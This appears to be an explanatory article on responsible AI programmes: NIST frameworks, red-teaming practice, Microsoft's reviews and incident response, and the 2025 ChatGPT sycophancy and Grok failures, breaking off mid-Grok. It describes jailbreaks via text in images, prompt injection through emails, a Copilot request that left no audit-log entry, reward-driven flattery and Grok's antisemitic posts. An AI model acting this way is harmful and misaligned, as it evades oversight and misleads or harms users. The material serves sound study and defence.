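# Responsible AI programmes and the place of adversarial testing within them

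## What a responsible AI programme contains

A responsible AI programme is the set of policies, roles, reviews, tests, monitoring and incident response that an organisation uses to manage the risks of its AI. Companies that develop AI models run such programmes, and so do many of the banks, hospitals and public agencies that buy models from them. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is probably the best-known component. In it, people or software tools try to make a system behave harmfully or insecurely so that the organisation can fix the faults they find. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that people tout it as a panacea when it is "only a small part of a more complete set of tools".

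In the United States, a common reference point for what a full programme contains is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and splits these into 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something that should be true of a well-run organisation. NIST does not intend them as a checklist or a fixed sequence. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment, with the same four functions. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI of every kind.

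### A bank releases a chatbot

Suppose a retail bank wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about cards, fees and missing payments. It rents a large language model from a developer, writes instructions for it, and connects it to the bank's help pages and to the accounts of logged-in customers.

The govern function covers what the bank has to set up before this project and maintain after it. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, a named manager owns the chatbot, somebody keeps an inventory of the bank's AI systems, and staff get training for their part in the process. Because the model comes from an outside supplier, the bank also needs a contingency plan in case the model fails. These arrangements affect the chatbot's behaviour indirectly. When a tester reports a fault, somebody must have the job of reading the report and the authority to delay the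 launch.

The product team does the mapping with lawyers, security staff and the people who answer the phones today. They write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each problem would be, and how much risk the bank will tolerate. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to the framework, lists risks they can start from. The chatbot may "confabulate", for example by confidently inventing a fee waiver. It may leak personal data, or infer it correctly from scattered clues. It is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker makes it behave in unintended ways by typing text into the chat or planting text in a document that the chatbot will later read. The bank then uses the list of risks to make a first go/no-go decision, and it may well conclude that a better search page would be enough.

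If the project goes ahead, the testers start work. Under the measure function, the bank starts with the most serious risks, tests in conditions close to real use, records which risks it cannot measure, and involves people who did not build the system. None of the 72 subcategories mentions red teaming by name, but it falls under those on safety and security. A tester would find practical guidance in a document such as Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*. Microsoft, which runs a large programme of its own, advises a mixed team of security specialists, experts in the product's field, and ordinary users who did not help develop it and who run into harms that an attacker would not think of. The first round is open-ended. The team lists the harms it finds, then tests for them in later rounds and adds new ones to the list. The testers examine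 both the underlying model and the finished application, since either can have faults, and they repeat the tests with and without the safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces a risk, such as safety training, a content filter, an approval step or a limit on access. The testers record the input and output for every finding so that an engineer can reproduce it.

In the release review, named people other than the testers decide, on the evidence gathered, whether a system such as the bank's chatbot may go live and on what conditions. The review is part of the manage function. The bank can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk. If the red team got the chatbot to promise refunds that the bank does not give, the engineers might restrict it to quoting the published fee schedule and require a human to approve any change to an account. The testers would then try again, and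 the reviewers might allow a launch to a small share of customers, with a written note of the remaining risk. The reviewers are usually responsible for the launch date as well, which is one reason to include someone who is not.

After release, operations, security and compliance staff take over and watch the system for misuse, faults and changes in behaviour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), sorts this monitoring into six categories. The news brief *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists them as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report's web page (NIST, 2026) lists questions that remain open, including how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing. A bank has to answer both before it can draw up a staff rota.

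Sooner or later something goes wrong, so a programme needs a plan for responding to incidents. NIST's 2024 profile defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Other definitions also include near misses, so the number of incidents counted depends heavily on the definition used. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued jointly in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable autonomous agents, but the sequence suits the bank too. Its staff would notice the odd answers, keep the logs,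 switch the chatbot off, check the repair before switching it on again, and tell the customers concerned.

Responsibilities are less clear when the fault lies in the rented model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work. Bank supervisors have begun to look at deployers. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, wrote a framework for its examiners that covers, among other things, banks' use of AI in customer service. It has headings for risk tiers, vendors, testing, performance monitoring and internal audit.

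### Where red teaming came from

According to Majumdar and his co-authors, the colours in "red team" and "blue team" go back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, which the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The aim was to find flaws in one's own plan by having capable people argue and act for the other side. After the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 2001, the US military made this a formal discipline and trained officers to challenge their superiors' assumptions.

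Computer security adopted the idea with a narrower aim. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency sent independent evaluators to attack classified systems and report the weaknesses, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. A security red team may also test doors, badges and whether staff will give a password to a friendly caller.

Red-teaming spread quickly in generative AI. Few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that called on NIST to set rigorous standards for red-team testing before public release, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative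 AI* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but red-teaming continued.

Military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out. According to Majumdar and colleagues, AI red teaming has largely lost this role, because most teams receive a finished model and look for prompts that break it. Such a team would never ask whether the bank's chatbot should have access to accounts at all. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, argues that whose interests the exercise protects depends on who defines bad behaviour by the model. A bank's own testers will readily look for answers that cost the bank money, but they are more likely to overlook answers that cost its customers money.

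### Which question each kind of check answers

People use "testing" for several activities that yield quite different knowledge.

| Kind of check | Question | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Can someone make the system fail, and how? | A tester coaxes the chatbot into promising a refund |
| Systematic measurement | How often does a known fault occur? | The team runs 1,000 typical questions and counts false answers |
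| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Could the model give serious help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon? | The model's developer tests this, normally before the bank gets the model |
| Audit | Did the organisation do what its policy or an outside standard requires? | Auditors check that each serious finding has an owner and a retest |
| Monitoring | What is the system doing now, with real users? | Staff read a sample of live conversations |

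The first two are the easiest to confuse. Microsoft states three times that red teaming does not replace systematic measurement, and warns against using particular examples to judge how widespread a harm is. If a tester gets one false refund promise after forty attempts, the bank knows that the fault exists but not how often it affects customers, because the tester, unlike customers, was trying to cause it. A fixed set of typical questions gives an estimate of that rate, though a rougher one than people tend to assume. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 1,000 questions with no false answers are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 150 false answers a month if customers ask 50,000 questions a month. The set also covers only faults that somebody thought of, which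 is why Microsoft puts a round of manual red teaming before the measurement.

A pilot study by NIST (2025) shows how much results can differ between testing methods. NIST put chatbot applications through three types of test: a pre-defined set of prompts, red teaming by people who tried to break the application's rules, and field testing by people who used it in a realistic way. The tasks were harmless stand-ins, such as keeping the plot of a television series secret to represent protecting private information. On a risk scale with a maximum of 10, one travel planner scored 0.72 with the fixed prompts and 2.88 under red teaming, so the prompts alone would have made it look very safe. A meal planner scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts but only 3.39 under red teaming. An application for television fans had its highest risk score, 4.29, in field testing. The exact figures deserve little weight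 because they are example scores from a pilot, the fixed sets held only three to eight prompts, and the human tests also drew on questionnaires, but they still suggest that one method should not be used as a substitute for another.

Dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if its safeguards failed, whereas adversarial testing checks whether they hold. Capability evaluators therefore often test a version with the safeguards removed. One common measure is "uplift", or how much more successful people are at a harmful task with the model's help than people without it. These methods are also still being developed. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for public comment in November.

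### A certifiable standard, and frameworks for the most capable models

NIST doesn't issue certificates for its framework, but an organisation that wants one can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern the AI it builds or uses. It has the same structure as the older ISO standards for quality and information security. The organisation defines the scope, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and the impact of its systems on people, chooses controls and justifies the ones it leaves out, audits itself, and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks this work and returns for periodic surveillance audits. The standard requires organisations to verify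 and validate their AI systems but leaves the choice of methods, including adversarial testing, largely to them. A certificate is therefore evidence of how the bank manages AI, not an assessment of the chatbot itself.

In frontier safety frameworks, developers of the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, link dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. A developer names a capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and describes the threshold at which it would become dangerous. The developer then commits to testing for it at stated points and specifies the protections that must be in place before a model past the threshold may go further. Because the commitment is conditional, people who disagree about how soon such capabilities will arrive can still agree on what to do when they do. The obvious weakness is that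 the developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test, and can revise the document. For the bank, such a framework is at most a reason to trust the supplier on catastrophic risks, and has no bearing on whether the chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee.

### From a policy to fewer people harmed

All these arrangements rest on a chain of assumptions: a policy exists, people carry out the testing it calls for, the testing finds faults, engineers fix them, the system behaves better, and fewer people come to harm. Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A published policy shows only that the policy exists. A red-team report can show that testing took place and found something, but only a retest after the repair shows that the system has improved, and only data from actual use could show a fall in harm. Majumdar and colleagues place the weak point in the middle of the chain, arguing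 that red teaming is merely a performance unless an organisation tracks the findings, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

Organisation theorists call such breaks decoupling, a gap between what an organisation professes and what it does, or between what it does and what that achieves. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) introduced this distinction. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not follow the rule. For example, the bank's policy requires red teaming before every release, but the team skips it for an update it calls minor. In means–ends decoupling, everyone follows the rule but it fails to bring about the intended result. The red team runs its tests and the engineers block every prompt it found, but customers keep losing money because the chatbot misreads ordinary questions that no attacker would ask.

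How a failure is classified depends partly on the wording of the policy. If the policy commits the bank to fixing serious findings, ignoring one is a breach of policy. If it commits the bank only to testing, a bank that tests and fixes nothing has complied with the policy, and the failure is a mismatch between the programme's means and its ends.

Bromley and Powell consider the means–ends gap the more common and consequential of the two, and expect it to be a particular problem where the link between activities and results is unclear. Under those conditions, organisations build increasingly complex internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals. AI safety seems to meet those conditions, since the worst harms are rare and nobody counts the lesser ones reliably. In 2024 NIST wrote that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents,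 and that inclusion in the public databases was decided case by case. Research on corporate social responsibility faced the same problem earlier. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for shifting the question from whether companies carry out their activities to how those activities affect the environment and society.

It is hard to tell whether a red-team exercise has made a system better, even when results improve afterwards. If complaints about a bank's chatbot halve in the year after its first red-team exercise, the exercise may be the cause. But the supplier may also have released a better model, or customers may have given up on the chatbot and gone back to the phone.

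## Microsoft's release reviews, red team and incident response

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* is probably the fullest public account of a responsible AI programme at any large company. The third edition, published in September 2026, covers the internal rules, the reviews before release, several product launches and the faults that people reported afterwards. Because Microsoft is describing its own programme, the report is better evidence of how the programme is organised than of its results.

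### The rules and the people responsible for them

The rules are in the Responsible AI Standard, an internal document that dates from 2019. Over the past year Microsoft rebuilt it with the help of more than 80 employees from over 30 teams. The new Standard distinguishes three layers of technology: models, the platform services that customers use to build their own AI, and finished applications such as the assistant Copilot. Each layer has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out what a product can do and which uses need extra checks.

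Additional scenario requirements apply in particular cases, including the most advanced models, agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), and chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. For these chatbots, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to prevent human-like behaviour and set boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stricter protection for young people. Because the scenario requirements are separate, Microsoft can change the rules for agents without rewriting the rest.

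Two chapters divide the duties by role. The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft makes. The new Deployer Chapter covers other firms' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers to the public through its own websites and products. In that role Microsoft, like the bank with its rented chatbot, depends on what the developer tells it. The team has to read the developer's documentation, evaluate the risks of its own intended use, record the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead, and write an incident plan. If the use is on Microsoft's restricted list, the deployment cannot proceed.

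The Responsible AI Council is at the top of the programme and meets quarterly under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. They oversee how their own divisions follow the Standard, with help from division leads and from "champions" inside the product groups. They have the power to hold a product back, but they also run the businesses that want to ship it. A central unit, the Office of Responsible AI, writes policy and runs the most demanding reviews, and a committee of the board receives regular updates on progress.

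### Who hands what to whom

The product team starts a release by answering a small set of factual questions in an internal tool, which then directs them to the requirements for the product's level of risk. A careless answer could lead to a risky product facing less demanding requirements, so Microsoft has added quality checks to catch such errors. The team maps the risks, runs tests, adds safeguards and submits the case to specialists in responsible AI, who respond with recommendations and further requirements.

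Some products also need a Sensitive Uses review by the Office of Responsible AI. A team must report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples are software that prioritises access to healthcare, systems that issue safety alerts in industrial workplaces, and computer vision in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble.

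At Microsoft, the level of risk determines who does the red teaming. According to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary filing with the OECD, product teams do their own manual red teaming unless a product counts as high risk, and reviewers check the results before launch. High-risk models and products go to the central AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams. Its findings help to decide what the measurement staff test at scale and what the product team has to fix. Under its frontier safety framework, Microsoft will also pause development and deployment of a model with dangerous capabilities if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

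### What the red team learned from its first 80 operations

Microsoft set up the AI Red Team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool image classifiers and similar models. Its work changed after the release of ChatGPT, when the company began adding language models to more and more products. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from this work, several of which explain how the team chooses what to test.

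The testers start from a possible harm and work backwards to the attack that could cause it, because the same language model is far more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Simple attacks tend to work about as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when they wrote the same kind of instruction across a picture.

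Many of the failures can happen without an attacker. The team has posed as users who are grieving or who talk of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot responds. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The repetition matters because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so a single picture is weak evidence of bias.

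Other faults are in the software around the model. In a video-processing application, the testers found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which no benchmark of the model's answers would have revealed. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to reach internal systems. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

The team now uses an automated tool, PyRIT, to generate attacks and score the responses, but it still relies on experts to judge answers about medicine or weapons. It doesn't expect to finish the work, because a determined attacker can eventually get almost any output from a language model. Its aim is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. These lessons are plausible and come from a lot of experience, but the testers chose the cases to illustrate them. The testers report no failure rates across the 100 products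 and no comparison with products that were not red teamed.

### How often the central team gets involved

Two of Microsoft's annual reports together give a rough idea of how selectively it uses its central testers. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has the figures for 2024, and the 2026 edition has the later figures.

| | 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI cases submitted for review | over 1,300 | nearly 2,500 (July 2025 to June 2026) |
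| AI Red Team operations | 67 | over 100 (calendar year 2025) |
| Review cases per operation | about 19 | about 25 |

There were about 20 review cases for each operation, so most releases almost certainly went ahead without a dedicated operation by the central team. They relied on the product team's own red teaming and on automated measurement. This is a sensible use of scarce experts if Microsoft correctly identifies the risky products at the start. In 2024 the central team tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its family of small language models.

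The ratio is very approximate. The latest figures cover periods that overlap by only six months, so the rise from 19 to 25 is weak evidence that central testing has fallen behind. Operations and releases are also different units. The first 80 operations covered more than 100 products, while a review case may be as small as a new model underneath an existing application, or support for more languages.

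The Sensitive Uses team received over 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. The programme also reviews AI that is not generative, so these cases are not a subset of the 2,500.

These are all counts of work done. The count of 2,500 cases would be the same if the reviewers had approved every one without changes. Microsoft does not report how many releases its reviewers stopped, delayed or allowed only on conditions, how many faults the red team found, or what share of those faults the product teams fixed before launch.

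### Two image generators, from raw model to release

The individual case studies show more clearly what testing changes. The most detailed covers two text-to-image models, MAI-Image-1, which Microsoft launched in autumn 2025, and its successor, MAI-Image-2, from spring 2026. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks, and began by filtering related material out of the training data so that the models would be less able to depict it.

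The team then tested MAI-Image-1 with no external safeguards. It produced some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Next, the team switched on filters that check both the user's request and the finished picture, and tried a set of internal attack prompts. A small number of the resulting images needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors for these. It then repeated the test on a public benchmarking platform, where the strengthened filters blocked further images and left only highly ambiguous ones.

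In the last round, which dealt with children, the testers noticed that the model might draw them when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive so that it would block more pictures, including some harmless ones. Safety thresholds nearly always involve this trade-off, and Microsoft decided that the extra refusals were worth it.

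MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. People reviewed more than 2,000 of its images and found very few that might be harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. These appeared sporadically, with no pattern the team could trace to a particular fault. The safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children.

The team then added further protections for each place where people would use the model. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, it ran central evaluations and added stricter filters for images of children. In Bing Image Creator, which is open to consumers, it added instructions that steer the model away from risky requests, and AI "image judges" that examine the finished pictures. (Microsoft researchers have found significant weaknesses in evaluations that rely on one AI system to judge another.) Assessment teams reviewed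 the results at every release checkpoint.

Testing the bare model first and then adding safeguards one layer at a time is good practice, because the team could see what each layer contributed. Outsiders can't see this, because Microsoft reports "a small subset" and "additional images" without giving the numbers. By the same arithmetic as for the bank's chatbot, even a clean result on 2,000 images would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.15%, or 1,500 bad images per million, and that assumes users ask for much the same things as the testers did.

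The company has given such numbers before. For its Phi-3 models, a team repeated a cycle it calls "break-fix" several times. In each round, it prepared safety data, trained the model on them, evaluated it, had the red team attack it, and used the faults to prepare better data. On average, the models produced 75% less harmful content in tests afterwards. Testers found that a later Phi-4 model that accepts speech guessed sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of test prompts. After the team added a written instruction not to do so, the figure dropped to 0.4%.

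These are before-and-after measurements of a safety outcome, although they concern behaviour in tests and not harm to users. The 75% reflects the whole cycle, including new training data and ordinary evaluations, so the red team's contribution is unknown. The 0.4% holds only while the instruction is in place, and anyone can download a Phi model and leave the instruction out.

### Copilot Cowork and the approval step

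Copilot Cowork is an agent within Microsoft 365, the company's office software. It carries out tasks that users describe in ordinary language, such as emailing a document or rearranging a calendar. This makes mistakes more serious, since Cowork may send the wrong file to the wrong person. It underwent a Sensitive Uses review because it can take such actions.

The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks: jailbreaks, harmful content, unreliable results, and prompt injection through the emails and web pages that the agent reads. The product team then built its own tests for these risks. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives neither a success rate for the attacks nor the baseline for the comparison.

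It is more specific about the safeguards. Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before sending or changing content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can access only what that user can access. It flags suspected injections, marks its output as AI-assisted, and refuses to assess individual employees' performance.

The approval step follows from earlier advice by Bullwinkel and colleagues on the red team, who told developers to assume that a language model will produce arbitrary output if it receives text from an untrusted source. Microsoft likewise designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed. A person who has to approve an email can still stop it after an injection has succeeded. But broad permission at the start, such as "reply to everyone who wrote today", may remove this later check, and people who approve dozens of actions a day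 may stop reading them. The limit on access also helps less for senior staff, because a finance director's agent can open whatever the finance director can.

Microsoft released Cowork to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The company describes the interval as a chance to find problems in real use and to confirm that the safeguards worked. It does not report which problems it found, or whether it changed the product because of them.

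Copilot Health, which draws on users' own records to answer medical questions, went through the same kind of review but needed different testers. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in the evaluations, along with members of the public. A main worry was that the system would fail to ask for a missing fact. For example, a user with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, although the combination can point to a blood clot. A clinician would think almost at once of this failure, which an attacker would have no reason to look for. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions and released it in May 2026 to selected adults in the United States.

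### What people report after release

Once a product is in use, reports of faults come from automated detection, employees and outside researchers, who use a portal run by the Microsoft Security Response Center. Specialists sort the reports and, for a serious one, assemble a team to contain the problem and find its cause. When they confirm an issue in one AI service, they open parallel cases for others that use similar models. Lessons from a later review go to engineers and policy staff. In 2025 Microsoft wrote standard playbooks for AI incidents on 13 topics and rehearsed them in exercises.

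The centre received over 11,000 submissions that year, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The shares below show how Microsoft classified them.

| Classification of the case | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Information disclosure (someone can see data they should not) | 21.3% |
| AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Spoofing (passing as someone or something else) | 7.8% |
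| Not a safety harm | 7.4% |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have) | 5.6% |
| Remote code execution (running one's own code on another's computer) | 5.0% |
| Microsoft could not reproduce the problem | 4.5% |
| Five smaller categories together | 7.4% |

In about 40% of the cases, the investigators found no vulnerability or safety harm, or could not reproduce the problem. Microsoft warns in an endnote that the underlying data are noisy and that the chart is "directional". The classification also depends on Microsoft's "bug bar", the document in which it defines what counts as a fault and how serious it is. The company added new categories to that document during the year.

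These figures show that people report faults and that somebody investigates them, but not whether the products are becoming safer. More reports might mean worse products, more users, or more researchers looking. Telling these apart would require the number of incidents per user or per conversation over several years, with a stable definition of an incident. Microsoft publishes no such rate, and no comparison of harm to users before and after it introduced a safeguard. It also doesn't state how many of the 11,000 submissions concerned AI, so dividing 600 by 11,000 doesn't give the share of AI reports that turn out to be serious.

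In its previous report, Microsoft wrote that every "incident-level" event in 2024 involved people deliberately misusing its products, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. How reassuring this is depends on which events reach the incident level.

### A gap in the audit log

A fault from 2025 shows how much can depend on that judgement. Companies that use Microsoft 365 rely on an audit log that records who opened which file. According to Microsoft, external researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to read files without leaving an entry in the log. A second, internal logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft's investigators could search more than 90 million security logs for affected customers. They found no evidence of harm and no confirmed exploitation, and engineers repaired the audit log.

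Microsoft names no researchers and gives no date, but its description matches a fault that Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, reported in July 2025. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he explains that he only had to ask Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, and the log did not record the access. He found the fault by accident, when he noticed missing entries while testing a product that depended on the log. An ordinary user could therefore cause the same gap unintentionally by phrasing a request that way.

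This makes the search of 90 million logs harder to interpret. The internal records may well show which files Copilot opened, but an employee copying secrets before leaving for a competitor could look much the same in them as one who only wanted a short summary. The finding of "no confirmed exploitation" therefore does not rule out exploitation.

The two accounts also differ on how new the problem was. Microsoft presents it as a "novel" issue that tested its response. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed the same fault about a year earlier. If so, Microsoft responded quickly only after the fault was found a second time. Korman reported it in early July, saw Copilot's behaviour change within a week, and learned that the full repair would arrive on August 17.

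Korman objected most strongly to what Microsoft did next. The company rated the fault "important", one step below "critical", and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security staff use to track a known vulnerability. It said customers did not need to do anything because they would receive the repair automatically. On August 14 it told Korman that it did not plan to inform them. heise online's *AI assistant*, a news report from the days after the repair, also found that Microsoft had told neither the affected customers nor the public. The public AI Incident Database now lists the fault as *Incident 1218*, based on Korman's disclosure.

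The repair did not fill in the log entries that were already missing, so Microsoft's reasoning does not work here as it would for a fault that ends when the software is repaired. A hospital or law firm that had used the log to find out who opened a confidential file had no reason to check again.

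## Two chatbot updates that went wrong in 2025, ChatGPT and Grok

Companies update chatbots far more often than they launch them. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it added the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. An update usually attracts less attention than a launch, but it can reach every user within two days. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In July, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to praise Hitler in public. Both companies reversed the changes within days and published explanations. OpenAI's explanation is far more detailed, so more is known about its mistakes, but they were not necessarily worse than xAI's.

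### ChatGPT's April update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

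The problem arose in training. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, and the result depends on how they are weighted. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model learning to exploit quirks in the people who rate it instead of improving its answers. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

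OpenAI describes four kinds of check that a model goes through before an update.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed test sets) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model comes across in long use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers about suicide and health | Presumably passed, since a failure would have blocked the launch |
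| A/B test (a small group of users gets the new version) | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety checks included red teaming only for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and the company does not mention any for this update. Before the original launch of GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to its filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A red team that tested only for malicious use would probably have missed the flattery anyway, but one that posed as a grieving or troubled user, as Microsoft's sometimes does, would have had a better chance of finding it.

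None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. This gap between policy and testing is a clear case of decoupling. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

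The expert testers came closest to noticing the sycophancy. None of them explicitly reported it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people had misgivings they could not measure. It says it launched the update because of positive signals from users in the A/B test. A week later, it wrote that this was "the wrong call."

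The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then judged it partly by the same kind of data. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure whether or not its advice was good. A short trial also reveals little about how a chatbot's constant agreement affects users over months.

It is harder to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers have vague misgivings about updates that turn out fine. If they have misgivings about every update, their warning about this one was weak evidence of a problem. But delaying the update by a week would have done little harm, and it would have given the testers time to work out what was bothering them.

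The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts.

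In its first account, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. It disclosed the testers' misgivings three days later in a second account, without which outsiders would have known only about a training error.

The second account also sets out new release rules. OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely or A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Volunteers would also test some versions before general release. The company had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It promised to announce such changes in future and list their known limitations.

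These rules address both the missing test and the decision to go ahead. Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the faulty version or its replacement. OpenAI could have shown whether its new tests would have stopped the April release by running them on the withdrawn model and publishing the result. The rule on qualitative warnings is harder for outsiders to check, because they learn of a blocked launch only if the company announces it.

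### Grok's sixteen hours in July

Grok replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, so its mistakes are immediately public. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the code that feeds instructions to the chatbot, and the update restored old instructions that the company had meant to retire. One of them led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

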